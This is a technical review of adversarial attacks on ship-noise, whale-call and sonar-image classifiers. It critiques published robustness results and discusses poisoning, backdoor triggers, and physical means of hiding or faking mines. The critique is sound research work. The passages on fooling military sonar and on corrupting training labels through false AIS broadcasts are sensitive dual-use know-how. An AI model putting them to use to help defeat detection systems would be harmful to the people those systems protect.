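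The next table gives accuracy on ShipsEar in per cent, first under FGSM and then under PGD.

| α | ResNet18 | DenseNet169 | STM | UATRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 67.9 / 53.1 | 31.6 / 23.3 | 15.9 / 8.1 |
| 0.02 | 62.4 / 53.6 | 36.3 / 12.0 | 24.9 / 21.2 | 0.5 / 0 |
| 0.03 | 38.3 / 25.4 | 20.3 / 5.1 | 22.4 / 19.9 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.04 | 24.7 / 12.2 | 12.7 / 3.5 | 22.4 / 19.9 | 0 / 0 |
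| 0.05 | 18.0 / 8.8 | 9.0 / 3.0 | 20.8 / 17.8 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.06 | 13.2 / 6.9 | 5.5 / 2.8 | 20.1 / 18.7 | 0 / 0 |

On DeepShip, every network's accuracy fell below 20% at α = 0.06. PGD reduced the accuracy of ResNet18, DenseNet169 and UATRT almost to zero, while STM's levelled off at around 15%.

These figures are accuracies, not attack success rates. If ResNet18 started at 90% and the attack never corrected a mistake by accident, its fall to 13.2% corresponds to a success rate of about 85%. The study did not test random noise of the same size as a control. The linear example suggests that such noise would reduce accuracy only slightly, but nobody has shown this for these networks.

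Under attack, all four networks confused small craft (motorboats, pilot boats and sailboats) with passenger vessels on ShipsEar. On DeepShip, they labelled many tankers as cargo ships, a mistake they already tended to make without an attack. This pattern is expected of an untargeted attack, which only has to push a clip into the closest wrong class.

Labelling a ship as background noise would be a more serious error for a navy, because a system that raises an alarm when it detects a ship would miss the target. In the example clips that Feng, Zhu and colleagues show for ResNet18, the attack caused this error on two recordings, one from the class of fishing boats and tugs and one from the class of ocean liners and ro-ro ferries. The study ran no targeted attack, so it is unknown how often an attacker could cause this error on purpose.

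The team also used Grad-CAM to draw heatmaps of the parts of an input that most influence a class score. The marked regions moved after the attacks, but I would expect that with almost any change of label, because a map for "cargo ship" normally differs from a map for "tanker". The heatmaps therefore add little to the accuracy figures.

The study doesn't report the number of steps or the value of δ for PGD, so PGD at α = 0.03 may not have had the same budget as FGSM at α = 0.03. PGD clearly did more damage in the table, but it is uncertain how much of that came from recomputing the gradient.

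STM's accuracy never fell below about 18%, although a large enough perturbation should take any network to zero, as it did UATRT. Each class makes up between 18% and 22% of the ShipsEar test segments, so a network that gave every clip the same label would score about as well as STM did. STM may have still identified one class correctly while misclassifying the others. The attack may also have got stuck: when a network is extremely confident, its loss is so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient's sign then stops changing the input. A tester who sees such a plateau should compute the loss from the raw class scores, add random starting points and raise the perturbation limit until accuracy reaches zero. Until someone does that for STM, its plateau is weak evidence of robustness.

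### Whether scaling explains the rankings

Feng, Zhu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks withstand small perturbations better than Transformers, and that the standard Transformer withstands large ones best. But, following earlier papers, they normalised the spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1 for the convolutional networks and 0.5 for the Transformers.

A change of 0.01 is 1% of a standard deviation in the first case and 2% in the second. The Transformers therefore faced a perturbation twice as large relative to their data. To correct for this, one can set the Transformers' results at α beside the convolutional networks' results at 2α:

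| Change in standard deviations | ResNet18 | DenseNet169 | STM | UATRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 62.4 / 53.6 | 36.3 / 12.0 | 31.6 / 23.3 | 15.9 / 8.1 |
| 0.04 | 24.7 / 12.2 | 12.7 / 3.5 | 24.9 / 21.2 | 0.5 / 0 |
| 0.06 | 13.2 / 6.9 | 5.5 / 2.8 | 22.4 / 19.9 | 0 / 0 |

Much of the convolutional networks' advantage disappears when the budgets are matched. At the smallest matched budget, DenseNet169 leads STM by five percentage points under FGSM, down from 36 in the unmatched table, and trails it under PGD. ResNet18 keeps a clear lead there. UATRT remains the weakest throughout, so scaling does not explain all the differences between the networks. But STM, the other Transformer, is at or near the top from 0.04 upward, so these results don't support a general rule about Transformers. They also come from a single trained copy of each network, the most accurate of five.

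The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's advice to normalise to a standard deviation of 1. Feng, Zhu and colleagues tested all four networks on ShipsEar at both scalings and found that a standard deviation of 1 generally gave higher accuracy under attack. They suggest that the smaller scaling amplifies high-frequency perturbations. But scaling treats all cells alike, and a simpler explanation is that the same α is twice as large relative to the smaller data values. Doubling α from 0.02 to 0.04 cut ResNet18's accuracy under FGSM by 38 points, so halving the scale of its data could easily cause the sharp drop that the team saw.

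Changing the units doesn't help or hinder an attacker, so the fair test again compares the smaller scaling at α with the larger at 2α. One result goes against the scaling explanation. With MFCCs as input and α above 0.025, STM did better at a standard deviation of 0.5, though this is weak evidence given STM's odd plateau.

### Mel-spectrograms against MFCCs

The study also found MFCCs more robust than Mel-spectrograms, especially below α = 0.04. Without an attack, ResNet18, DenseNet169 and UATRT scored about 92% with MFCCs, and STM scored nearly 90%. At α = 0.06, the convolutional networks fell below 20% and the Transformers below 30%, with STM more than 20 points ahead of UATRT.

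The factor of two cancels in this comparison if a given network received both kinds of input at the same standard deviation, but a change of 0.06 still means something different in each representation. A Mel cell describes one narrow band, while an MFCC describes a wave-shaped pattern across all the bands. Low-order MFCCs also usually vary far more than high-order ones. One overall scaling leaves those differences in place, so the same α can be tiny for one coefficient and large for another.

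Feng, Zhu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the discrete cosine transform, which they think reduces the effect of part of the perturbation. But their method adds the perturbation to the network's input, which for MFCCs is the transform's output, so the transform can't filter it. To find out which front end is safer, a tester would have to alter the waveforms of the same recordings within the same decibel limit, then process the results with both front ends.

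### Signal-to-noise ratios that do not add up

To show that the perturbations were small, the study reports the ratio of signal power to perturbation power for each attack:

SNR = 10 · log10(Ps / Pn).

For FGSM, these figures can be checked by hand. Every cell changes by exactly α (unless its gradient is zero), so the perturbation's power is α². Data with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 has a power of 1, so an α of 0.06 gives a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 24.4 dB, and an α of 0.01 gives 40 dB. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the ratios are 18.4 and 34 dB.

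The reported ratios are lower, at about 15 to 16 dB for α = 0.06 and 22 to 24 dB for α = 0.01. A different definition of signal power could shift all the values by a constant, but not change the gaps between them. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.06 must lower the ratio by 15.6 dB, whatever the data, but the reported fall is between 7.0 and 8.4 dB. For UATRT the ratio even rises slightly between α = 0.02 and α = 0.03, which is impossible if the same clips were used for both.

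The calculation may have used amplitudes where the formula requires powers, which would give a fall of 7.8 dB, close to what the study reports. Another possibility is that each figure comes from different example clips. Neither guess explains why the Transformers' ratios aren't about 6 dB below those of the convolutional networks, as they should be if the Transformers' inputs had half the spread. This discrepancy also casts some doubt on the matched table above, which relies on the paper's written description of the scaling.

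The ratios therefore can't support the study's conclusions. The study treats STM's high ratios as a sign of robustness, but with FGSM the ratio depends on α and the data, not on the network's robustness. It also calls PGD the less visible attack because its ratios are higher, which is true in 21 of 24 cases. FGSM changes every cell by the maximum allowed, while PGD can change some cells by less, so a modest difference would be unsurprising if the budgets were equal.

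### Pictures that no sound produces

Even a correct ratio would measure changes to the spectrogram image rather than to the sound. An attacker who wants a sound file needs a waveform that produces the altered spectrogram, and such a waveform may not exist.

The cells of a spectrogram are not independent. With 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds, neighbouring frames share 15 milliseconds of sound, so a sound that changes one column normally changes the next as well. The Mel bands overlap too. With 128 bands up to 8,000 Hz, the lowest are only about 14 Hz apart, well under the 40 Hz that a 25-millisecond frame can separate. By this estimate, about 55 of the 128 bands are too close together for the frame to resolve. FGSM may raise one of these bands and lower its neighbour, which real sound can hardly do.

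Five seconds of sound fill about 498 such frames, so a developer who wants 512 columns has to fill the last 14 with padding. A spectrogram attack can alter even those columns, which contain no sound.

*Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (Tian, Long and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes turning spectrogram perturbations back into audio exactly as intractable, because the transform is nonlinear. An attacker can still look for the waveform whose spectrogram comes closest, but that waveform may lack the part of the perturbation that fooled the network. An attack on the spectrogram can therefore make changes that an attack through sound cannot, so its success rate will tend to overestimate how often an attack through sound would succeed.

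### What an operator would notice

Feng, Zhu and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible to human hearing for α up to 0.06. They base this on the ratios and on spectrograms from before and after an FGSM attack on UATRT, which look alike up to that value. They did not run a listening test, and the attack altered spectrograms without producing any audio to play.

The main difficulty is that spectrogram cells hold logarithms. If their standard deviation before scaling was 10 dB, a change of 0.06 standard deviations is 0.6 dB, which nobody would see in a colour picture. But raising a cell by 0.6 dB takes 15% more power. If the added sound has no fixed phase relation to the ship's, it can be only about 8 dB weaker than the ship in that band, and a listener might well hear it. If the attacker can match the ship's phase exactly, the added sound needs only 7% of the ship's amplitude, which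 makes it about 23 dB weaker. To lower a cell, the attacker must cancel part of the ship's sound, and unrelated noise can't do that on average.

The same 24.4 dB measured on the spectrogram may therefore correspond to an added sound anywhere from 8 to 23 dB below the ship's. Sonar operators also use displays other than Mel-spectrograms. A steady pattern too faint to see in five seconds could form a line on a narrowband or DEMON display after several minutes. To support a claim that operators would notice nothing, researchers would need to play them clean and altered recordings in random order, show them their usual displays, and count how often they can tell which is which.

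### Altering the waveform and attacking unknown networks

A tester can avoid impossible spectrograms by altering the waveform. Each step of the spectrogram calculation is differentiable, so the chain rule carries the gradient back to the individual pressure values:

∂Loss/∂x = ∂Loss/∂F(x) · ∂F(x)/∂x,

where F is the transform from waveform to spectrogram. FGSM and PGD then work as before, and the result is a sound file by construction. This approach also covers networks with no fixed spectrogram to alter, such as CATFISH and the raw-waveform network in *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*.

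Tian and colleagues studied transfer using two datasets, ShipsEar and UrbanSound8K, a collection of street sounds. They wanted perturbations that fool unknown networks, whether those networks take waveforms or spectrograms. Ordinary attacks rarely transferred from one kind to the other. On UrbanSound8K, perturbations computed on a waveform network succeeded 96.0% of the time against waveform input but only 19.0% against spectrogram input. Those computed on a spectrogram network succeeded 88.6% of the time against spectrogram input and 23.7% against waveform input.

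The proposed remedy is to attack two surrogates together, one of each kind. The attack takes a weighted sum of their class scores, with weights η and 1 − η, computes the loss on that sum, and backpropagates the gradient to the waveform. One surrogate tends to dominate when the weights are equal, so at every step the method gives more weight to the surrogate whose output is farther from the joint output.

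On UrbanSound8K, with a version of FGSM that carries momentum from step to step, the adaptive weights raised success against the spectrogram surrogate from 73.8% to 89.8%. Success against networks that the attack had not used was much lower:

| Input of the attacked network | Surrogate itself | Other ordinary networks | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 96.6% | 35.4 to 62.6% | 6.8% |
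| Spectrogram | 89.8% | 29.0 to 68.9% | 6.1% |

The averages that Tian and colleagues report, 46.5% and 47.7%, include the surrogates. Without them, the averages are 36.5% and 39.3%, which better indicate how well a black-box attack would work. Another of their experiments shows how much the attack weakens when the attacker doesn't know the network. The attack fooled the spectrogram version of ResNet18 90.3% of the time when that network was one of four surrogates, but only 50.7% of the time when the team used just the other three.

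The study's ShipsEar results appear only in plots, not in a table. The adaptive method again beat equal weights against both kinds of network. This is the most direct evidence that perturbations of ship noise transfer between networks, but all the networks were trained on the same small dataset, which may have inflated the transfer.

Tian and colleagues let each value of the waveform change by at most 0.01, but the strength of that change relative to the ship noise depends on how loud the recording is. If the recordings use the common range from −1 to 1, the limit is 40 dB below the loudest possible value. The perturbation is at least 20 dB weaker than a recording with a typical amplitude of 0.1, but it can be as strong as one with a typical amplitude of 0.01. A limit in decibels relative to each clip would be easier to interpret.

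A waveform attack still assumes the attacker can edit the file. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* goes further by computing sound that must travel through water.

### The whale-call classifier

Research on attacking underwater sound classifiers began slightly before the work on ships. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on neural network whale classifiers*, a 2021 paper by two high-school students, Kurtin and Yu, describes attacks on a network that detects the calls of North Atlantic right whales. They had 30,000 labelled two-second clips from buoys, about 7,000 of which contained a call. Their network, an early image classifier called AlexNet, labelled 92.52% of the test clips correctly and found 87.40% of the calls.

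The study tested three white-box attacks. FGSM was the fastest. DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the nearest boundary between classes and moves the input just across it, took about nine times as long. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, took about 180 times as long as FGSM. DeepFool did the most damage and left the spectrograms looking unchanged. Most of the attacks caused missed detections by making the network label clips "no whale". Overall accuracy is a poor measure of missed detections, since a network that never detected a whale would still be right on about 77% of the clips.

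Kurtin and Yu judged by eye that FGSM perturbations became noticeable above 0.015 on spectrograms scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Feng, Zhu and colleagues put the limit at 0.06 on inputs with a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 1. Relative to the inputs' standard deviation, the two limits differ by a factor of at least four, so "visually indistinguishable" means little without a proper test.

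The report is most useful on black-box attacks, which little ship-noise research covers. One attack, Square, changes small squares of the spectrogram at random and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. It needed up to 7,500 queries per clip and took about 1,700 times as long as FGSM. For the other attack, the students built a surrogate by having the target network label 54,503 clips, about 30 hours of sound, and training a second network on those labels.

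The surrogate reached similar accuracy, but only strong FGSM perturbations transferred from it to the target. DeepFool worked very well on the surrogate and had no effect on the target. This makes sense because DeepFool stops just past the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary lies elsewhere. The perturbations that are hardest to see may therefore be the least useful to an attacker who doesn't have the network. Kurtin and Yu acknowledge that thousands of queries would be easy to notice.

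They also tested two defences. The first was adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked clips as well as clean ones. They generated new FGSM perturbations of varying strength, up to 0.03, throughout training. The second was to blur each spectrogram slightly before classifying it. Blurring lowered accuracy on clean clips by at most one percentage point, and adversarial training lowered it by up to six. With both defences, accuracy was about 92% on clean clips and 86% under the strongest attacks.

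The blur may have worked partly because of how the spectrograms were prepared. The originals had 100 by 55 values, which the software enlarged to 224 by 224 to fit AlexNet, so each value became about nine pixels. If the attacks altered the enlarged picture, as the description suggests, they could add detail finer than any real spectrogram contained. Blurring removes that detail and little else. An attack on the waveform could not add such fine detail, so the blur might help much less against it. The report also doesn't describe an adaptive attack, in which the attacker computes the gradient through the blur, although a blur is easy to differentiate.

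### Universal perturbations and poisoning

Nobody seems to have published a universal perturbation for ship-noise classifiers. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* suggests future research on one that works regardless of background noise. The closest maritime result is in *Black Box Universal Adversarial Attack*, which targets software that transcribes ships' radio messages. It argues for a universal perturbation on the grounds that an attacker can't know a message in advance and has no time for thousands of queries while someone is speaking.

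The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It starts with many candidate noises, keeps those that cause the most errors, and combines and alters them to form the next generation. The same approach could work on ship noise, but that remains untested. Transcribing speech is a very different task from choosing among a few classes of vessel. A test on ship noise would have to start the perturbation at random moments, because an attacker at sea doesn't control where the classifier cuts its clips.

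Poisoning studies on ship noise also appear to be missing, so the evidence again comes from other sounds. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) attacked a road-vehicle classifier that uses Mel-spectrograms and was trained on recordings from Melbourne intersections. With fewer than 0.5% of the training labels changed, the attack succeeded almost every time against the chosen class. In Feng, Zhu and colleagues' split of DeepShip, 0.5% would be 35 training clips, or less than three minutes of sound.

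A backdoor is a subtler kind of poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger to some training clips and labels those clips as a chosen class. The trained network then behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) used clicking sounds, at varying volumes and positions, to make one network misidentify voices as any of up to 50 chosen speakers. Clicks might also be a convenient trigger under water, where they are common because shrimp and whales produce them.

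Most labels in ship-noise datasets come from AIS, so a crew could put wrong labels into a dataset by broadcasting a false vessel type near a public hydrophone, without access to anyone's computer. Researchers could use the public recordings to test whether a few such passages would corrupt a classifier.

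## Testing classifiers of active sonar echoes and sonar images

Active sonar gives an attacker options that passive sonar does not. The classifier identifies an object by how it reflects a pulse, so the object's owner can try to mislead the classifier by reshaping, coating or turning the object, placing other things beside it, or answering the pulse with a false echo. The published attacks instead alter finished sonar images, and the main doubt about them is whether anyone could produce the same changes in the water.

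### One echo

In the simplest case the classifier receives the echo of a single pulse, or ping, as a waveform. Many sonars send a chirp, a ping whose frequency slides through a band, and then compare the recording with a copy of the chirp at every possible delay. This squeezes each reflection into a short spike. Two surfaces give separate spikes if their distances from the sonar differ by more than about

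c / (2B),

where c is the speed of sound (about 1,500 m/s in seawater) and B is the bandwidth. For a bandwidth of 45 kHz, that is 1.7 cm.

An object's front reflects sound first, then its edges and rear, and a hollow metal shell can keep ringing after that. A mine and a rock of the same size may therefore return equally strong echoes with different timing. Young, Hines and Pecknold, of Defence R&D Canada, describe the task as distinguishing true targets from clutter, the echoes of natural objects. Operators usually do this by looking at time-frequency displays, but they argue that human hearing could help too. If they are right, an attacker who fools a network may still have to fool a human listener.

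An attack on a raw echo would work like the waveform attacks on ship noise, but no English-language study appears to have tried one on active sonar before an image is formed. Nor does anyone seem to have published a new attack on sonar images in 2025 or 2026. *Angle-distance decomposition based on deep learning for active sonar detection* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2025) describes one network that could be tested, which estimates a target's direction and distance separately and then combines them. An attack could mislead this network without changing any label. For example, delaying the echo by 10 milliseconds would make the target appear 7.5 m further away, so the tester would have to measure success in metres and degrees.

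The 1988 collection of mine and rock echoes is a poor substitute for such a test because it stores each echo as a list of signal strengths, and a slightly changed list may not correspond to any possible echo.

### From pings to pictures

A side-scan sonar turns each ping into one line of an image, with each echo placed along the line according to its delay. Software stacks the lines as the vehicle moves forward. Steiniger, Groen and colleagues (2021), in *A study on modern deep learning detection algorithms for automatic target recognition*, used an 850 kHz side-scan sonar to produce images with pixels 10 cm on each side. At the ten pings per second they consider, an image of 600 lines takes a minute to collect.

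A forward-looking sonar receives echoes from a fan of directions at once and forms a full image from each ping. The classifier can receive many images of the same object within seconds, so an attacker who spoils one image achieves little. *RSOD* (2026) introduced a dataset of 3,929 such images covering ten object categories, and says the objects typically have little texture detail.

Synthetic aperture sonar gets a finer image by combining many pings. Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, show the steps with a small-scale version that works in air. They moved a loudspeaker and four microphones along a 5 m rail in steps of 5 mm and sent a chirp at each stop. For every point in the scene, the software calculated when its echo should reach each microphone, shifted the recordings by those delays and added them up. Echoes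 from that point reinforced each other and the rest mostly cancelled. The image's pixels were 0.9 cm across.

Before such an image enters the network, Blanford and Williams convert each pixel's strength to decibels and rescale it:

z = (level − highest level + 20) / 20.

The brightest pixel becomes 1, and every pixel more than 40 dB below it becomes −1. An attacker with logical access can change a black pixel from −1 to −0.9, a barely visible change. If that pixel's true level was 60 dB below the brightest, a real sound would have to raise it by 22 dB to have the same effect.

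The rescaling could also help a physical attacker. A reflector 10 dB brighter than anything else in the picture would lower every other pixel by half a unit, though not below the minimum of −1. The attacker wouldn't need to know the network's weights, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Highlight, shadow and speckle

An object on the seabed usually shows as a bright patch, the highlight, with a dark patch behind it where the object has blocked the sound. The shadow often says more about shape than the highlight does. If the sonar is at height H above a flat seabed and an object of height h lies at horizontal distance r, the shadow has length

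s = r · h / (H − h).

When the sonar is 10 m above the seabed, an object half a metre high at a range of 30 m casts a shadow 1.6 m long, or about 16 pixels in Steiniger and colleagues' images. Burying the object to half its height would shorten the shadow to about 0.8 m.

Steiniger and colleagues drew their training labels around the highlight and shadow together, and mirrored the images from one side of the vehicle so that shadows always fell to the right. Their detectors clearly learned this pattern. All three raised false alarms on two natural hillocks that had a highlight and a shadow, and holes in the seabed were a main source of false alarms for the best detector. An adversary could presumably cause false alarms in the same way by piling up sand.

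Speckle is the grain that covers the rest of the picture. Each pixel collects echoes from many small irregularities, which reinforce or cancel one another depending on their exact distances. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2020) give the standard derivation in *Training with Noise Adversarial Network*. The sum of the echoes has two components, each following a bell curve with mean zero and the same variance, so its amplitude √(a² + b²) follows a Rayleigh distribution. The standard deviation of the amplitude is 52% of its mean, so neighbouring pixels differ a great deal even on perfectly uniform sand.

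A single speckled pixel is almost useless for identifying what lies there, but the statistics of a larger area can distinguish sand from gravel or a smooth hull from a rough rock. Speckle also makes attacks harder because its pattern depends on exact distances. The pattern changes when the vehicle returns on a slightly different path, so a perturbation fitted to the old pattern may no longer fit.

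### The Noise Adversarial Network

The Noise Adversarial Network simulates sonar noise rather than an attacker. Ma and colleagues built it to help a detector cope with speckle. It is a small side network attached to Faster R-CNN, which draws boxes around objects and labels them. During training, the side network estimates a noise variance for each internal feature map, draws random noise of that strength with Rayleigh-distributed amplitude, and adds it to the map. The detector learns from the noisy and clean features together.

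The side network controls only the strength of the noise. The noise pattern is random and training lowers the combined loss, so the method does not search for the most harmful noise. The noise also enters deep inside the detector, where an attacker in the water could not add it. An extra block adds speckle nearer the input. The team removes the side network after training.

The dataset had 216 images of bodies, shipwrecks and plane wrecks from photo-sharing websites. Ma and colleagues separated 168 for training and 48 for testing before cutting 25 crops from each image, so crops of the same image could not end up in both sets. Some data leakage is still possible, because images from different websites could show the same wreck.

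Ma and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. With both additions, mAP rose from 81.7% to 90.6%, almost entirely because of better results on bodies and plane wrecks. The noise tests are more useful for judging attacks. In these, the test images were multiplied by random speckle. At the highest setting, where the noise had a standard deviation equal to the pixel's own value, the unmodified detector's mAP fell to 29.2%, while the improved detector's was 87.3%. With a different backbone network, the corresponding figures were 5.9% and 79.6%.

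Random speckle alone can therefore ruin a sonar detector, so for sonar images the random-noise control should use speckle.

### The Lambertian attack

Three of the same researchers, Ma, Jiang and Yu, later built an actual attack, the Lambertian Adversarial Sonar Attack (LASA), which they describe in *Lambertian-based Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning-based Underwater Side-Scan Sonar Image Classification* (2023). They objected that existing methods came from photography and ignored how sonar forms an image.

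LASA uses the Lambertian model, which treats the seabed as a matt surface that scatters sound in all directions. In its common form for side-scan images, the brightness of a pixel is

I = K · Φ · R · cos θ.

Φ is the strength of the sound reaching the patch of seabed, R is the fraction the patch reflects, θ is the angle between the incoming sound and a line perpendicular to the patch, and K is a constant. Some versions square the cosine. A patch that faces the sonar looks bright, and one that the sound only grazes looks dim.

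The attack first factors the image into three parameters, which in this form of the model would be Φ, R and θ. It then computes how the classifier's loss depends on each of them. For the reflectivity, the chain rule gives

∂Loss/∂R = ∂Loss/∂I · K · Φ · cos θ.

The attack moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, once in the one-shot version and repeatedly in the iterative version, then multiplies them back together to produce the altered image.

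In shadows, where an object blocks the sound, Φ is close to zero, so changing the reflectivity has almost no effect. By contrast, FGSM applied to the pixels changes shadows as much as highlights.

But the model restricts an attacker less than it might seem to. If each pixel has its own Φ, an attack that may change Φ can brighten any shadow. The parameters of a real seabed are also linked. Raising a patch changes the angles of its slopes and casts a new shadow behind it, so changing the angles pixel by pixel while leaving the old shadows in place can describe a seabed that doesn't exist. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo physics" for radar attacks that model how a target scatters but ignore how the sensor forms the image. The same reservation applies to LASA, because it starts and ends with a finished image.

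On a dataset with three classes, the one-shot version of LASA lowered the accuracy of ResNet-101, a large convolutional network, to 7.31%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common classes. The iterative version lowered accuracy to zero. When LASA was used to force a particular wrong class, it succeeded 97.03% of the time. In these tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

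Aubard and colleagues' survey of sonar networks lists FGSM, PGD and DeepFool as the methods that LASA was compared with, and Ma, Jiang and Yu report a much higher targeted success rate for LASA than for earlier attacks. This ranking is meaningful only if the attacks have equal perturbation budgets. Increasing three multiplied factors by 5% each can brighten a pixel by nearly 16%, so a limit on the parameters is not comparable with the same limit on pixels. DeepFool is also poorly suited to comparing targeted attacks, since its standard form moves the input toward the nearest wrong class rather than a chosen one. Iterative white-box attacks often reduce the accuracy of undefended networks to zero, so that result is weak evidence of the sonar model's value.

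Ma, Jiang and Yu also found that training on LASA's examples made the classifier more robust. That is useful if real disturbances resemble these examples, but results from Blanford and Williams suggest they may not. They simulated a rough surface with Lambert's law, using a scattering strength matched to their measurements, and trained 14 small networks to tell simulated images from measured ones. On images of the surface alone, most networks scored above about 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks had more difficulty when the images also contained a measured target. So, at least in simple scenes, networks can detect differences between measured images and those simulated with a Lambertian model, and an attack computed with the model may depend on those differences.

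### ROSAR

In *ROSAR*, Aubard, Antal and colleagues (2024) started from the storm images in which black lines made a detector miss a harbour wall. They specified what a reliable detector should withstand, searched for images on which the detector failed these requirements, and retrained it on them.

The detector is a small version of YOLOX, another network that draws boxes around objects, and is light enough to run on an underwater vehicle. It was trained to find walls in side-scan images from the Portuguese harbour of Leixões. For each box, it outputs an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain any object, and a score for each class. Both safety properties require the objectness score to stay above a threshold and the correct class to keep the highest class score.

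The properties differ in what may happen to the image. The first, P1, lets every pixel x change by a fraction ε of its own value:

(1 − ε)x ≤ x′ ≤ (1 + ε)x.

Black pixels cannot change under this rule, so deep shadows stay dark. The second, P2, picks random horizontal lines and lets each pixel value x in them darken to between εx and x, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. A smaller ε in P2 therefore allows a larger disturbance.

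To find the breaking point for each object, the team ran PGD with a given ε for up to two minutes. If PGD found a counter-example, they saved the image and tried a smaller ε. Otherwise they tried a larger one. Each step halved the remaining range, for up to five steps. The program that runs PGD can also prove that no counter-example exists, but a proof for a network of this size required too much computation, so a pass means only that PGD found no counter-example in two minutes.

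This produced 1,017 training images for P1 and 1,462 for P2. A third set had 151 images with adversarial patches, which are small patterns pasted over the walls. The team computed the patches on a different detector, YOLOv5, and relied on the attack transferring.

Retraining raised the breaking points only a little. Under P1, the median rose from 0.73% to 1.37% of a pixel's value. Under P2, the median tolerated darkening rose from 4.56% to 6.41%, which matches the paper's headline gain of 1.85%. Halving the P2 range five times leaves an interval of 1.25 percentage points, so the gain is about one and a half search steps. PGD can choose the worst pattern within each line, which a wave cannot, but the search never went beyond 40% darkening. That is far less than in the real dropouts that prompted the test, which remove the whole signal from a line and leave it black.

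The retraining had a price, visible in the share of walls found and the number of false alarms:

| Detector | Clean images | Recorded at the surface | Recorded in a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82%, 76 false | 59%, 28 false | 74%, 143 false |
| Retrained for P1 | 54%, 15 false | 37%, 0 false | 53%, 32 false |
| Retrained for P2 | 53%, 24 false | 36%, 0 false | 56%, 46 false |
| Retrained on patches | 39%, 4 false | 30%, 0 false | 42%, 18 false |

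Aubard and colleagues interpret the drop in false alarms as a sign of more reliable detection. But average precision, which does not depend on a single threshold, barely changed, from 0.60–0.69 before retraining to 0.64–0.71 after. The detectors seem mainly to have become less likely to report a detection, so the original versions might be better for a vehicle that has to avoid walls.

This caution may also have inflated the robustness figures, because the search runs over the boxes that a detector reports. If the retrained detector no longer reports the difficult walls, its median is calculated from the easier ones. Comparing the breaking points only for walls that both detectors find would remove this effect.

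### What an adversary could physically change

An adversary who wants to hide a mine or imitate one has several means, all of them cruder than editing pixels.

| Means | What changes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the object | The length of the highlight and the outline of the shadow | The sonar may approach from another direction |
| Reshaping it | The timing of reflections, and the highlight and shadow together | One shape has to work from every side |
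| Coating it with absorber | The highlight weakens | The shadow remains |
| Placing rocks or reflectors nearby | New highlights appear, usually with their own shadows | The new objects are visible too |
| Releasing bubbles | Sound weakens on its way through, and the bubbles reflect some of it | Bubbles rise and drift |
| Transmitting a false echo | A bright spot appears, perhaps inside a shadow | The device has to answer ping after ping and can hardly darken anything |

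*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) says that bubbles from sources such as ship wakes and biological activity can create acoustic shadows and false targets without an adversary. It also lists deliberately created false targets as a threat, and says that representative attack examples for underwater sound are difficult to generate.

An adversary could not physically produce most of the published perturbations by these means. P1 would require adjusting every visible patch of seabed separately. In P2, a bubble cloud close to the sonar could darken whole lines, but not in the pixel-by-pixel pattern that PGD computes. ROSAR's patch would have to be a mat of materials with different reflectivities, and it would look different from each side. LASA's parameters are the closest to being physically achievable, since a coating changes reflectivity and digging changes slopes,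 but the adversary would have to control them at the scale of pixels.

That scale makes a perturbation difficult to reproduce on the seabed. In the images of Steiniger and colleagues, a snippet of 47 by 47 pixels covers a square of seabed 4.7 m on each side, divided into 2,209 patches, one for each pixel. To reproduce a 1% perturbation, the adversary would have to set the reflectivity of each patch to within a fraction of a per cent and keep currents and sediment from disturbing it. Speckle would still vary by about half its mean from patch to patch, in a pattern nobody can know before the vehicle passes.

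Shadows are even harder to alter, because no direct sound from the sonar reaches the seabed there, so paint, coating or gravel inside the shadow changes almost nothing. The adversary can change the shadow's outline by changing the object, or fill the shadow by transmitting sound. A transmitting device must place its energy in the right part of the echo, where one 10 cm pixel corresponds to 133 microseconds. Unless it can predict the next ping, it has to hear the ping first, so its false echoes appear only at its own distance from the sonar or beyond.

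To darken a highlight by transmitting sound, an attacker must cancel the echo. The wavelength at 850 kHz is 1.8 mm, so cancelling 99% of the echo's power requires aligning the two sounds to within about 0.03 mm of path length while the vehicle is moving. An absorbing coating is far easier to use but gives no control over individual pixels.

### Attacks on radar images

Research on synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radio echoes much as synthetic aperture sonar does from sound, has gone further with these constraints. According to *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), perturbing individual pixels would require breaking into the radar system, which is hardly feasible. Researchers have therefore limited their attacks to things an adversary could put in the scene.

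*Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) divides an image into target, shadow and background, and allows added reflectors only on the target. This attack succeeded more often than the baseline against nine classifiers. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated corner reflectors, which reflect waves back toward their source, and looked for arrangements that work as the viewing angle changes. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the network, the attack succeeded against one classifier 69.1% of the time. This is well below LASA's success rate for targeted attacks, but the task was much more realistic. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) instead weakens the target's echo, and restricts the position and strength of the change to what a jammer could plausibly produce.

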